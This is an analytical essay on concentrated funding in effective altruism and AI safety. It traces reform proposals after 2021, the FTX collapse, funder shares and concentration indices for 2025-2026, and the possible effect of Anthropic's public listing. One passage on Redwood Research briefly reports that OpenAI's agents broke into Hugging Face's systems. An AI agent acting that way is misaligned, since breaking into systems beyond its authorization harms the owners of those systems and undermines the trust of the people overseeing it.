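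Coefficient also offered to recommend grants to the newcomers, based on each donor's preferences. It was advising more than 20 donors on AI safety. It said the grants it recommended were typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollars Good Ventures spent in the area, partly because they included good projects that Good Ventures had declined. Donors who follow this advice can fund such projects, but they still rely on Coefficient's staff to find them. Coefficient also referred donors to independent advisers, including Longview Philanthropy. Coefficient did not name any grantee that had used a match to start research its existing funders would not support.

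## What reforms did insiders propose, and how were they answered?

Cremer had asked for broader changes than the prizes and the separation of EA Funds, which left the largest donors in full control of their own money. In the December 2021 post about their paper, Cremer and Kemp called on effective altruism to break up its big funding bodies, make its organisations less reliant on the movement's money and on technology billionaires, protect whistle-blowers, pay for criticism, give ordinary members some control over grants, and make funding decisions transparent. They also wanted more academically credible work, a wider range of disciplines, less glorification of individual thinkers, and fewer documents withheld as information hazards. They listed these proposals in a single paragraph and did not say who should carry them out.

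### Who could break up a foundation?

In the discussion under the post, a researcher asked what each demand on the list would mean in practice. The researcher could not see who would break up the big foundations. The movement has no authority over Good Ventures, although Moskovitz and Tuna could have chosen to divide their money among several independent grantmakers.

The researcher also doubted that academic review was better than the movement's own. The researcher argued that journals often require papers to be novel or interesting, which has little to do with whether they help anyone make a decision, and that some disciplines had bad intellectual and political cultures. EA Forum readers could criticize a report after publication, often more usefully than two referees could beforehand. The researcher granted that journals were a good option in many cases. Forum readers are probably good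 at catching faulty calculations, but most of them belong to the movement, so they are less likely to question the assumptions members share, which were the ones Cremer worried about.

Other items drew shorter objections:

- Whistle-blower protection normally operates inside one organisation, and Cremer and Kemp had not explained whether they wanted that or a scheme for the whole community.
- If Open Philanthropy was meant to pay for criticism it disagreed with, purely to keep the community's thinking healthy, Cremer and Kemp had not explained how.
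- Pooling small donors' preferences would be valuable, but not as a replacement for large donors with concentrated expertise.
- Nobody can diversify a movement's academic backgrounds by decree, and changing its core message to attract other people has costs.

The researcher wanted more funders but thought little would change if they were too alike. If they differed too much, some would regularly pay for work that others considered harmful, and the movement would split or become too vague to be useful. Another commenter replied that even similar funders make it less likely that an applicant loses everything by upsetting one person. They also thought effective altruism was already at least three movements, concerned with poverty, animals and existential risk, and that separate funders might make it clearer who was paying for what. The reply is convincing about personal grudges, but less so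 about applicants whose ideas all the funders dislike.

### Cremer's experiments

After MacAskill and others offered to pay for criticism, Cremer wrote a longer list for funders, *EA Structural Reforms*, with comments from Kemp. She separated the reforms she was fairly sure of from those she thought worth studying. For each reform in the first group, she wanted the movement to hire someone full-time to work out the options and implement one.

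The boldest proposal in the first group was that members should make funding decisions collectively within five years. She proposed starting with two experiments. In one, members would distribute small pots of money in a safe cause area using different voting methods. In the other, a random sample of members would evaluate the decisions of an existing grants committee. Every method would start with a public exchange of arguments and end with a vote. This might be by simple majority or by quadratic voting, in which casting one vote on an option uses one credit, two votes use four and three use nine, so people save their votes for what they care about most. Subject experts would always take part, and their views would carry appropriate weight.

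This is much more cautious than the original paragraph. A random panel that checks a committee's work is very different from direct democracy, which a commenter under the 2021 post had called "a really bad solution" for running anything that has to get things done. The panel would also be cheap, and the committee could compare the panel's judgements with its own.

Cremer also wanted each institution to cut its reliance on the movement's money by 50 per cent within five years, so that it would have to convince outsiders that its work was good. This proposal was less carefully worked out, since it could mean halving either the amount of money or its share of income. An institute with an income of $10 million, $9 million of it from effective altruist donors, would shrink to $5.5 million if it halved the amount, and would still get 82 per cent of its income from the movement. To halve the share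 from 90 to 45 per cent without giving up existing grants, it would have to raise its outside income from $1 million to $11 million. A national security think tank might manage this, but an institute that studies how AI could end humanity would find it far harder and might start choosing projects to suit its new donors.

The tentative list included giving good journalists full access to the movement's institutions, surveying how differently members think, and taking strategy, funding and hiring decisions away from institute directors. It also included a "counter foundation" to investigate effective altruist and other philanthropies. Different people would have run it, with its own donations and a minimum budget that rose with the movement's spending. It would have paid some critics a salary, rather than the one-time prize a contest offers.

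Cremer held back her reasons for each proposal until funders showed that they were interested. By her account, MacAskill's team never followed up.

### A new donor, for nine months

The FTX Future Fund, launched in February 2022, met one of Cremer's demands unusually well. It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and in principle up to $1 billion. It also gave independent part-time grantmakers their own budgets. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* presents this as a decentralised approach, on the grounds that large funders do not always know about the best opportunities.

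By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which about $20 million went to AI. More than 100 people had become regrantors, and they had chosen 168 of the projects, but these were mostly small and received $31 million, or 23 per cent of the money. The fund's own staff picked 25 projects and gave them $73 million, or 55 per cent. The staff also selected the regrantors and could reject their choices. Cremer later said she had thought the regranting was great, although as far as she knew nobody had collected data on how well it worked.

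The programme also showed that two of Cremer's aims, transparency and independent judgement, could conflict. The fund did not publish a list of its regrantors, so applicants could not find out whom to approach. Some members defended the secrecy on the grounds that known regrantors would face flattery from acquaintances and proposals tailored to their tastes. Secrecy may therefore have made the regrantors' judgements more independent, but it also made the programme less transparent.

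Some of the larger grants went to people close to the fund. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund gave $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview, which listed both Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, and MacAskill, one of the fund's advisers, as advisers. These ties do not show that the grants were bad, but the detailed conflict-of-interest reports on Cremer's list would have covered them.

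When FTX collapsed in November 2022, Beckstead and colleagues resigned from the fund, writing that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes researchers at top universities who had never received their money, and others who were trying to return it before anyone ordered them to. Korbinian Kettnaker had to leave his doctoral programme at Cambridge, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*. Two linked charities that housed several of the movement's main organisations paid the bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022 (Effective Ventures, *EV updates*).

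Without FTX, the field had lost its main alternative to Open Philanthropy, and many of the grantees who had relied on FTX now needed Open Philanthropy's approval. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Open Philanthropy explained that it would have more projects to choose from and would have to fund a lower percentage of them. It invited applications from people who had lost grants in its own areas, including AI risk, but held them to its usual standard and guaranteed nothing. It eventually recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, and supported some organisations separately.

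### Would the reforms have caught a fraud?

Critics thought FTX had proved them right. In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer blamed how the movement was organised. When Griffes shared the essay, a reader pointed out that Cremer did not regard longtermism or utilitarianism as the main driver of what had happened.

Others saw an ordinary fraud that had fooled almost everyone. One reply to the essay, under *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, compared foreseeing it to predicting share prices. Hedge funds spend billions for a slight advantage in knowing which companies will fail, it argued, so a charity may have practical reasons not to spend its resources on finding out, however its institutions are set up. FTX's professional investors missed the fraud too, but each had risked only part of a portfolio. The movement was counting on FTX for a large share of its future money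 and had lent its reputation to Bankman-Fried.

Some people inside the movement had relevant information. A group of employees left Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, in 2018. In the discussion under the fund's resignation statement, people who had worked there or knew the staff described complaints about extreme risks and poor control over money, though one former employee disputed parts of this account. Another former employee had warned at least a handful of people at the time. Someone from Lightcone Infrastructure, which had accepted FTX money partly because it expected more freedom with it, had privately told colleagues that Bankman-Fried had a reputation for dishonesty. The people who passed on such concerns seemed afraid of retribution and asked for confidentiality. None of them expected large-scale fraud. Another commenter had asked around in 2021 and heard only that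 the early staff had left on bad terms.

A safe way to report concerns might have brought these scraps of information together, and could have led organisations to take less of FTX's money or praise its founder less. It could hardly have exposed the theft of customers' deposits, because no one who might have used it is known to have had evidence of the theft. An investigation for Effective Ventures later found no sign that its staff or leaders had known about it.

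The case for giving members a vote on funding is weaker here. "Doing EA Better", a long critique discussed below, describes a forum comment that gave several well-supported reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried. Readers voted it down so heavily that its author eventually deleted it. The same readers might well have voted to take his money. More varied funding would not have helped anyone detect the problem either, but it would have limited the damage, since an organisation that gets a fifth of its income from one donor can usually survive losing that donor.

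Cremer thought her proposals were good ideas both before and after FTX collapsed, but she did not claim that the collapse had proved them right. She thought people who asked only whether the proposals would have prevented this particular disaster were missing the point, because such measures reduce many risks without eliminating any of them.

### Ten anonymous authors

In January 2023 about ten members of the movement, most of whom worked on existential risk, published more than 20,000 words of criticism under the title "Doing EA Better". They had written most of it before FTX collapsed. The critique of "shallow" and "deep" criticism, described earlier, is an extract from "Doing EA Better". They stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and their chances of funding. They accepted that funders were sincere in promising to welcome criticism but did not expect the promise to hold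 in practice.

Their anonymity is good evidence that the public assurances of December 2021 had not removed the fear, but it doesn't show how much concentrated funding was to blame. One commenter, who had also criticised the movement under a pseudonym, said that spreading power more widely would not have persuaded them to use their real name.

The ten wrote at length about how few people held power and how often those people moved between funders and grantees. Their first example was Luke Muehlhauser, who left the directorship of MIRI for Open Philanthropy in 2015. Less than two years later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, and its grants to the institute eventually passed $14 million. The ten stressed that they were not accusing him of malpractice. In a field this small, the people best able to judge an institute have often worked there, so a ban on such moves would lose a lot of knowledge.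 Disclosure would have a much smaller downside. The Long-Term Future Fund published conflict-of-interest statements in 2019, which revealed grants to housemates and friends of its grantmakers, but the ten believed it had stopped publishing them after August of that year.

They recommended Cremer's plan for funding decisions. They also proposed assemblies of randomly chosen members for major questions of strategy and how to divide money broadly, online tools that show where a large group agrees, and organisations run by their own staff. They did not want everyone to vote on everything. They said the movement's leaders had already rejected even small experiments in collective decision-making, with little explanation.

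The most detailed reply concerned membership. One critic wrote that if effective altruists controlled Open Philanthropy's spending, they would have about $10 billion to allocate, and many people would suddenly want to count as effective altruists. Excluding these newcomers would look undemocratic, but including them would probably cut spending on AI, pandemics and farm animals to almost nothing, because few people outside the movement prioritize these causes. Choosing an assembly by lot does not solve this, because if 1,000 newcomers joined a list of 4,000 members to influence the money, they could expect a fifth of the seats. Cremer's review panel would be less likely to attract such newcomers, since it would have no money to hand out.

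The same critic thought the authors wanted only some kinds of diversity, since people who call for it seldom ask for more religious fundamentalists or supporters of Donald Trump. The critic also disputed their claim that worker-run organisations do better, arguing that almost all successful companies are run from the top down. The first objection is a bigger problem for people who want a group to mirror the public than for those who want researchers with different methods.

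A separate argument concerned a remark by the economist Tyler Cowen, which the authors had quoted with approval. Cowen had noted that hardly anyone at the Future Fund foresaw the "existential risk" to the fund itself, and so doubted they could predict such risks to humanity. The blogger Scott Alexander answered with a parody in which a climate scientist is shot in a park, and a reporter asks why anyone should trust his forecasts for 2200 when he could not predict a shooting in his own neighbourhood. One reader thought a better comparison would be a climate institute that built its headquarters on a flood plain and bought no insurance. That seems closer to what happened, and it counts against the movement's management more than its research on AI.

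### Whose money is it?

Another reply stated its main objection in its title, "The EA community does not own its donors' money". This is correct about property, and members therefore have no right to spend Good Ventures' fortune. A donor who lost control of grants might also give less or stop giving. Moskovitz later withdrew from areas that his own advisers still favoured, so it is hard to imagine him paying for whatever an assembly chose.

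A donor who owns the money can still decide that other people would spend it better. Bankman-Fried's fund did this on a modest scale when it appointed regrantors. Most of Cremer's other proposals, such as disclosing conflicts of interest or protecting whistle-blowers, do not affect ownership.

Cremer also thought donors and their advisers owed the public an explanation because they claim to analyse risks on behalf of all humanity. In her view, anyone may ask who gets to influence the funding, and why. One member found this unfair, since it puts extra demands on people who try to protect the future while those who ignore it face no questions. Another answered that outsiders could be harmed by the movement's mistakes, as FTX's customers had been, and that this gave them some standing to ask.

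Another way to spread control of the money is to find more donors. "A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA", a forum post of November 2023, revived one of the movement's oldest ideas, that people should take well-paid jobs in order to donate. No single small donor can close an institute by leaving, and nobody has to persuade a billionaire to give up control. But replacing a large funder takes a lot of small donors. To match what the Future Fund committed in its first four months, 6,600 people would each have had to give $20,000. Small donors can more easily support a few unfashionable researchers than replace a large foundation.

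### Researchers consider their own future

In a 2023 "Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies", some existential risk researchers called for the field to make room for many methods and perspectives. Researchers can act on much of that without waiting for donors, through the papers they cite, the students they accept and the speakers they invite.

In *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023) imagined where the field might go. The team included Kemp and other researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, along with people from other universities, the Red Cross and elsewhere. They used ParEvo, a method in which participants build stories about the future in rounds, each adding to a story already begun. Popular stories branch and others die out. The participants then evaluate the results.

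Beard and colleagues believed that this community had never before applied such techniques to itself, though it often urges others to use them. They analysed the stories under three themes: conflict and rapprochement, who brings about change, and how the stories turn out. They concluded that the field needed ways to resolve conflicts, better plans for how its research might affect the risks it studies, and more thought about its aims and how it would recognise progress.

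The stories are not forecasts, and they came from people around one centre, but the conclusion about conflict fits what happened to "Democratising Risk". Cremer and Kemp had no neutral body to complain to about colleagues who wanted to stop their paper.

Kemp has since extended the argument from this field to whole societies. In his 2025 book "Goliath's Curse", a history of societal collapse, he argues that concentrated power and inequality make societies fragile, and that more democratic control would make them safer.

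### What became of each proposal

The most organised response from inside the movement came in 2023, when Wise, Gooen and Donald, in *2023 project on reforms in EA*, set out to sort through ideas for reform and recommend the most promising. Julia Wise read nearly everything that members had posted about reform over the previous year, and Sam Donald compiled a separate list for Open Philanthropy. According to The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that reads forum posts aloud, the three also consulted current and former leaders and specialists in subjects such as whistle-blowing. They took on a few projects, but most were too large for them.

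Even a popular reform, such as protecting whistle-blowers, could stall over practical details. One member suggested that a funder promise to pay the salary of anyone who lost a job for speaking up. Another warned that badly designed complaint systems can expose complainants, because the office that receives a complaint may pass it to the managers it concerns. A third pointed out that British law already protects whistle-blowers, although managers of small organisations often get round their own policies. In *Moving toward more concrete proposals for reform*, a member proposed paying people in advance to work out such details. The member thought a prize contest would not work because some reformers did not trust the likely judges.

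| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Break up large funding bodies | Not adopted. Open Philanthropy stayed in one piece and later encouraged other donors to join it. |
| Halve reliance on the movement's money | No common target. Some leading grantees decided to take only a minority of their income from any one source. |
| Pay for criticism | Adopted in the form of prizes in 2022 and 2023. No sign of a permanent counter-foundation. |
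| Let members influence grants | Tried in part. FTX gave budgets to people it had chosen, and Open Philanthropy matched small donors' gifts to EA Funds. No sign of votes or random review panels. |
| Protect whistle-blowers | Studied in 2023. No sign of a scheme for the whole movement. |
| Publish funding decisions | Partly in place before 2021, when Open Philanthropy already had a public grants database. Reasons for rejections mostly stayed private. |
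| Report conflicts of interest | No common rule. EA Funds removed some of its closest ties to Open Philanthropy in 2023. |

In November 2023, Wise and Gooen published *Further possible projects on EA reform*, which set out the ideas they had considered that summer. Some were finished, but most were "still available if someone wants to make them happen".

After settling with the FTX estate, Effective Ventures, the movement's main umbrella charity, planned to split its projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, into independent organisations within a year or two. The change spread legal and managerial control but created no new source of money, since Effective Ventures was not the movement's main funder.

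## Is the money less concentrated in 2026?

The largest funder will probably supply a smaller share of AI safety grants in 2026 than it did in 2025, but still more than half. Smaller funders are growing quickly and new ones have appeared. However, much of the new money comes from stock in AI companies, so the field could lose a large part of its income in a stock market crash even with more funders.

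### Eleven funders

Manifund has estimated what each of the main AI safety funders gave in 2025 and was likely to give in 2026. These funders include the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Schmidt Sciences, which mostly supports academic research with money from Eric and Wendy Schmidt. They also include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps, and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants in 2026.

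| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | 2026 (expected), $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 72% | 1,000 | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 350 | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 14% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 30 | 2% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 20 | 1% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
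| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 2% | 10 | 1% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1% | 6 | under 1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 4 | under 1% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | 1% | 3 | under 1% |
| Total | 554 | | 1,793 | |

Manifund gives only one annual figure each for the Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so this comparison uses each figure for both years. Leaving out both funds would change Coefficient's share by less than two percentage points.

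Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. It equals 1 if one funder gives everything and 0.1 if ten funders give equal amounts.

- In 2025, Coefficient's share contributes 0.722² = 0.521 and the other funders about 0.020, so the index is 0.54.
- In 2026, Coefficient contributes 0.558² = 0.311, Longview 0.038, the OpenAI Foundation 0.019 and the rest about 0.004, so the index is 0.37.

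An index of 0.54 is equivalent to a field with 1.8 equal funders, and 0.37 to one with 2.7. The field is therefore less concentrated than it was, but its index is still above 0.18, the level above which the American government's 2023 merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated. The smaller funders hardly affect this result. If we count only the first four rows, Coefficient's share still falls from 82 to 59 per cent.

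Coefficient's expected increase of $600 million is larger than the total all eleven funders gave in 2025. The other ten together would give about five times as much as before, rising from $154 million to $793 million. Applicants whom Coefficient turns down would therefore have far more money to apply for elsewhere, but Coefficient would also have more influence over the field's growth than ever.

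### How firm are the numbers?

The 2026 column consists of forecasts, some of them rough. According to its website, Longview had directed $89 million by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026, and Manifund doubled the difference to estimate its 2026 total. Manifund guessed $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, which had announced $130 million in grants at the time. If Longview moved nothing in the second half of the year and the OpenAI Foundation stopped at $130 million, Coefficient's share would be 67 per cent and the index 0.47, most of the way back to their 2025 levels. If only Coefficient fell short of its forecast, giving $700 million, its share would be 47 per cent.

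The 2025 figures are better but still incomplete, because Manifund counted only the grants that Coefficient had published. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a hostile account of the movement's spending, puts Coefficient's 2025 grants for "long-term and existential risk" at nearly $490 million out of roughly $840 million, with the great majority going to AI safety. If all $490 million had gone to AI, Coefficient's share in 2025 would have been 76 per cent. The total for all funders is at least plausible. Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy in 2023, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety.

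Some dollars appear in more than one row. Coefficient has given money to BlueDot, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund has made grants through Manifund. Longview is mainly an adviser, so its $350 million belongs to donors who may also give through other funds. Lightcone Commons started with money from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others, and Tallinn also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The table lists the organisations that choose or recommend grants. A table of donors would have fewer independent rows at the bottom, but Coefficient's row might split, since it advises other donors as well as Good Ventures.

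These figures leave out government funding. AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* describes the Alignment Project, a British programme backed by the UK and Canadian governments' AI safety institutes, among others, including companies, venture capitalists and philanthropists. It doesn't give the sums. Earlier grant data showed Canada, Australia and the European Union paying for many tests of dangerous abilities. If government grants came to about $207 million in 2026, Coefficient's share would fall to half. It is also harder to tell whose preferences decided a grant when a programme has several kinds of backer.

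The table also omits companies' spending on their own research, which may exceed many of the amounts listed. But some of the money it includes has little to do with extinction. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme, for example, covers model safety, but also cybersecurity, biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values the promised shares at $112 billion at the offering price. That averages $16 billion per founder, about twice the assets that Good Ventures reported in June 2024.

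A foundation that paid out 5 per cent of $112 billion each year would spend $5.6 billion. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would be $560 million, more than the total of the 2025 column. If the founders gave this money through seven equal foundations, each giving $80 million a year, adding it to the 2026 forecasts would reduce Coefficient's share to 42 per cent and the Herfindahl index to 0.22. By this measure, the pledge could reduce concentration more than any reform critics have proposed since 2021.

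The founders have not said how much, if any, will go to AI safety. One of them plans to contribute to a government savings scheme for children, according to the US Treasury secretary. Pollard also reports that many employees, who may become large donors themselves, cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The historian Benjamin Soskis, whom Pollard cites, finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

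Employees have a strong incentive to give. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic once offered early staff three dollars for every dollar they donated, and that about half of its employees take part in donation matching. Anthropic had 5,300 employees when it went public. Even a few hundred of them giving $1 million each would matter more to small organisations than another billionaire donor, because they could disagree with one another about what to fund.

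Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), shareholders must approve the plan, and the board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and the company's value rose by half, the fund could hold 7 per cent of a $2.25 trillion company, or about $158 billion, more than double the initial $75 billion.

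This fund is unlikely to give AI safety researchers a very independent source of money. Anthropic will wholly own it, and expects to keep its own safety and interpretability research inside the company because that work also has commercial value. Anthropic's example of what the fund could support is help for workers displaced by AI. Olson values the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion and notes that the foundation can appoint OpenAI's board. That may give it more influence over OpenAI's safety decisions than any outside donor has, but a researcher who wants to criticise OpenAI might prefer a different funder.

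### Who holds Moskovitz's stake?

Coefficient's main donors are also connected to Anthropic. Moskovitz was one of its earliest investors and served as a non-voting board observer. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The shares would now be worth billions of dollars.

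The public record does not confirm that the nonprofit is Good Ventures, though people in the field often assume it is, and the couple's spokesman declined to name the recipient. The latest tax filing in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer, and shows total assets of $7.94 billion. If Good Ventures did receive the stake, a foundation of that size would have become heavily exposed to one company. If another charity received it, Coefficient's budget may depend on Anthropic much less than critics suppose.

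The filing also shows that Good Ventures received $801 million in new contributions that year, more than half of its revenue. Its ability to give therefore depends on the couple's gifts as well as its own investments. Much of the couple's fortune came from Facebook. A fall in AI shares would hurt the foundation less if their gifts continued.

### Would more funders fall together?

The Herfindahl index doesn't account for whether funders own the same shares. Suppose an institute has five donors, each of whom supplies a fifth of its income and has a 10 per cent chance of stopping in any given year. If their fortunes are unrelated, the chance that all five stop in the same year is one in 100,000. If all five would stop in the same crash, the chance is one in ten, but the index is 0.2 in both cases.

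Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Stan also warns that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how investors value those companies. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which had a $36 million grant from Coefficient when OpenAI asked it to help investigate why OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

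The example shows how much a large grant can buy, but it is weaker evidence of dependence on AI shares. Coefficient made the grant before Anthropic listed, when Moskovitz was already rich. Dependence on AI shares is a greater danger for organisations that use new donations to expand in 2027. An institute that doubles its staff while share prices are high still has to pay them after prices fall. People who had counted on FTX's promises faced a similar problem.

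A donor could defend holding AI shares by arguing that they rise in value when AI advances quickly, which is when safety research is most urgent. If AI disappointed, the donor would have less money but also less reason to spend it. This argument holds if shares crash after slow progress, but not if they crash because of a serious accident or a war over computer chips, since researchers would then lose funding just as governments wanted their help. Selling some of the shares early would protect against such a crash, but the donor would miss any later gains on them.

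A donor with AI shares also has a conflict of interest. If governments imposed a long pause on AI development and Anthropic's shares lost half their value, the founders' pledge would shrink by $56 billion. Someone who planned to spend that money on malaria or animal welfare would have a charitable reason to oppose the pause, as well as any personal one. A donor who gives the shares away can no longer profit from them, but the charity that receives them has the same interest in the share price.

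### Too close to stop it?

Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead. The first complaint is about interests and the second is about beliefs, so they need different evidence. New donors could make the movement less dependent on AI companies without changing anyone's mind about posthumans. Even if the movement sold all its AI shares, it might still want a future that most people would reject, as Cremer and Kemp feared.

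Emile Torres, who worked on the first draft of "Democratising Risk", makes a similar prediction in harsher terms. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its listing to send billions of dollars to effective altruism.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies any link to effective altruism, although eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes him as a key figure in the movement's early days. There is evidence of his early interest in a guest post about his own donations that he wrote in 2010 for GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy grew. But his views in 2010 are weak evidence of how seven founders and several thousand employees will spend their money now, especially since the Trump White House has been attacking the movement and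 association with it has become politically damaging. The more the founders distance themselves from effective altruism, the less reason there is to expect them to follow Coefficient's advice on where to give.

Moskovitz's response to the listing is harder to reconcile with Williams's title. In the statement that Jacobine reproduces, he said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. Someone worried about the share price would be unlikely to say that on the day of the listing. Tallinn's priorities for his giving also include speed limits and off-switches for AI. These donors can therefore favour restraint, but statements are weaker evidence than grants. A better test of Williams's argument would be to compare how much they spend on campaigns that could reduce the value of AI companies with how much they spend on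 research that the companies welcome.

Jacobin presses this last point, arguing that research on making AI safe has often also made it more capable, that the money supports a circle of conferences, fellowships and think tanks for people already inside the movement, and that a problem which interests a company worth more than $1 trillion can no longer be called neglected. The first two claims are serious, and the large sums spent on training and recruitment give the second some support. The third confuses money for building AI with money for controlling it. All the grants in the 2026 column come to about 2 per cent of the more than $80 billion Anthropic raised in its offering. Companies do pay for their own safety research, but an outside researcher who wants to test whether a company's precautions are adequate can't rely on that company to fund the study.

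### Two funders or one twice as big?

In 2026 an adviser to large donors asked EA Forum readers whether they would rather have one Coefficient Giving at twice its 2026 size in 2027, or two Coefficient Givings that were each its 2026 size. The adviser preferred two, comparing the field to a monopsony, a market with many sellers and only one buyer.

The adviser's test for excessive concentration is whether another funder could become a grantee's main supporter if the current one left. This is better than counting funders, because ten small ones might be unable to replace one large one. By this test, AI safety had no real alternative to Coefficient in 2025, when the second-largest funder in the table gave $60 million. In 2026, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation could each take over as the main supporter of a few large institutes, if they chose to.

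The adviser has sat in strategy meetings where an organisation's staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. That is direct evidence of the anticipation that Cremer described, though an adviser who runs a fund and sells advice on alternatives has an interest in the conclusion, as the post openly admits. Other arguments for a second large funder are more practical:

- A single programme officer's mistake can decide whether an organisation survives.
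- A scandal or a loss of assets at one funder would damage the whole field.
- Grants of $100,000 and of $100 million need different timetables and different kinds of checking, so one organisation is unlikely to be good at both.
- Existing funders can't grow fast enough. Coefficient and GiveWell together distributed about $1.4 billion in 2025, so even if both doubled in a year they would reach only $2.8 billion.

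These arguments have good replies. A new foundation might hire its staff from Coefficient, which would weaken the old funder without adding a new point of view. New grantmakers would make more mistakes at first. Two funders may both pay for the same project, or each may wait for the other to fund it. The most serious reply is what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Several funders acting independently are more likely to support something harmful, because a project that most of them reject can still go ahead if just one of them funds it.

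A simple calculation shows that both sides can be right. Suppose each funder judges independently and has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project and a 40 per cent chance of recognising a good but unusual one.

| Arrangement | Chance that the harmful project gets money | Chance that the good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 10% | 40% |
| Two funders, either can pay | 19% | 64% |
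| Five funders, any can pay | 41% | 92% |
| Five funders, two must agree | 8% | 66% |

If each of five funders can fund projects alone, both good and bad projects are more likely to get money than with one funder. If at least two of the five must agree, good projects are more likely to be funded than with one funder, and bad projects are less likely. This gain disappears if the five think alike, because they then accept and reject the same projects.

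The adviser responded to the curse by saying that there would probably be fewer than fifteen large funders, and that they could share information. Even with fourteen funders acting independently, the harmful project would have a 77 per cent chance of getting money. Sharing information is a better answer, but it puts dissenters at a disadvantage. Requiring a second opinion reduces the good project's chances from 92 to 66 per cent, and the critics of 2023 already feared that an applicant who offended one funder would be turned down by the rest. Funders could limit this disadvantage by requiring agreement only on projects with a real chance of doing serious harm, such as work on dangerous biology, and deciding independently on criticism, history or social science.

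Berger has said that Coefficient "might grow a lot", but that there is plenty of room for other organisations and he does not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too much on any one funder, and he expects mid-sized donors to be unusually important.

### The people who choose

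More money does not necessarily mean more people deciding how to spend it. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. If they had to distribute the $1.8 billion forecast for 2026, each would be responsible for $30 million to $60 million. Manifund counts staff more broadly and arrives at about 110 people, of whom 70 work for Coefficient. The OpenAI Foundation had two people for an expected $250 million.

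Small grants are already much less concentrated than large ones. In 2025, Manifund made 234 grants averaging about $26,000, and Coefficient published 226 averaging about $1.8 million. A researcher who needs a few months' salary to try an unfashionable idea can therefore apply to several funders, but very few could support a team that needs $5 million a year for computers and staff.

Lightcone Commons, Habryka's platform, is meant to let more donors use good judges without handing their money to a single foundation. Applicants submit one short application, and the platform also takes applications from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Evaluators assess them, argue with one another and recommend grants, sometimes to organisations that never applied. Donors can read the applications and almost all the evaluations before they pledge any money. They can choose grants themselves or let an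 evaluator allocate some of their money, and a simulation shows them where that money would go.

When two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If one is giving $9 million and the other $1 million, the first pays $450,000 towards a $500,000 project and the second pays $50,000. This deals with a common problem in philanthropy, where each donor waits to go last in the hope that somebody else will pay for the obvious projects. Donors pay a 5 per cent fee, of which 3 points go to the platform and 2 to the evaluators.

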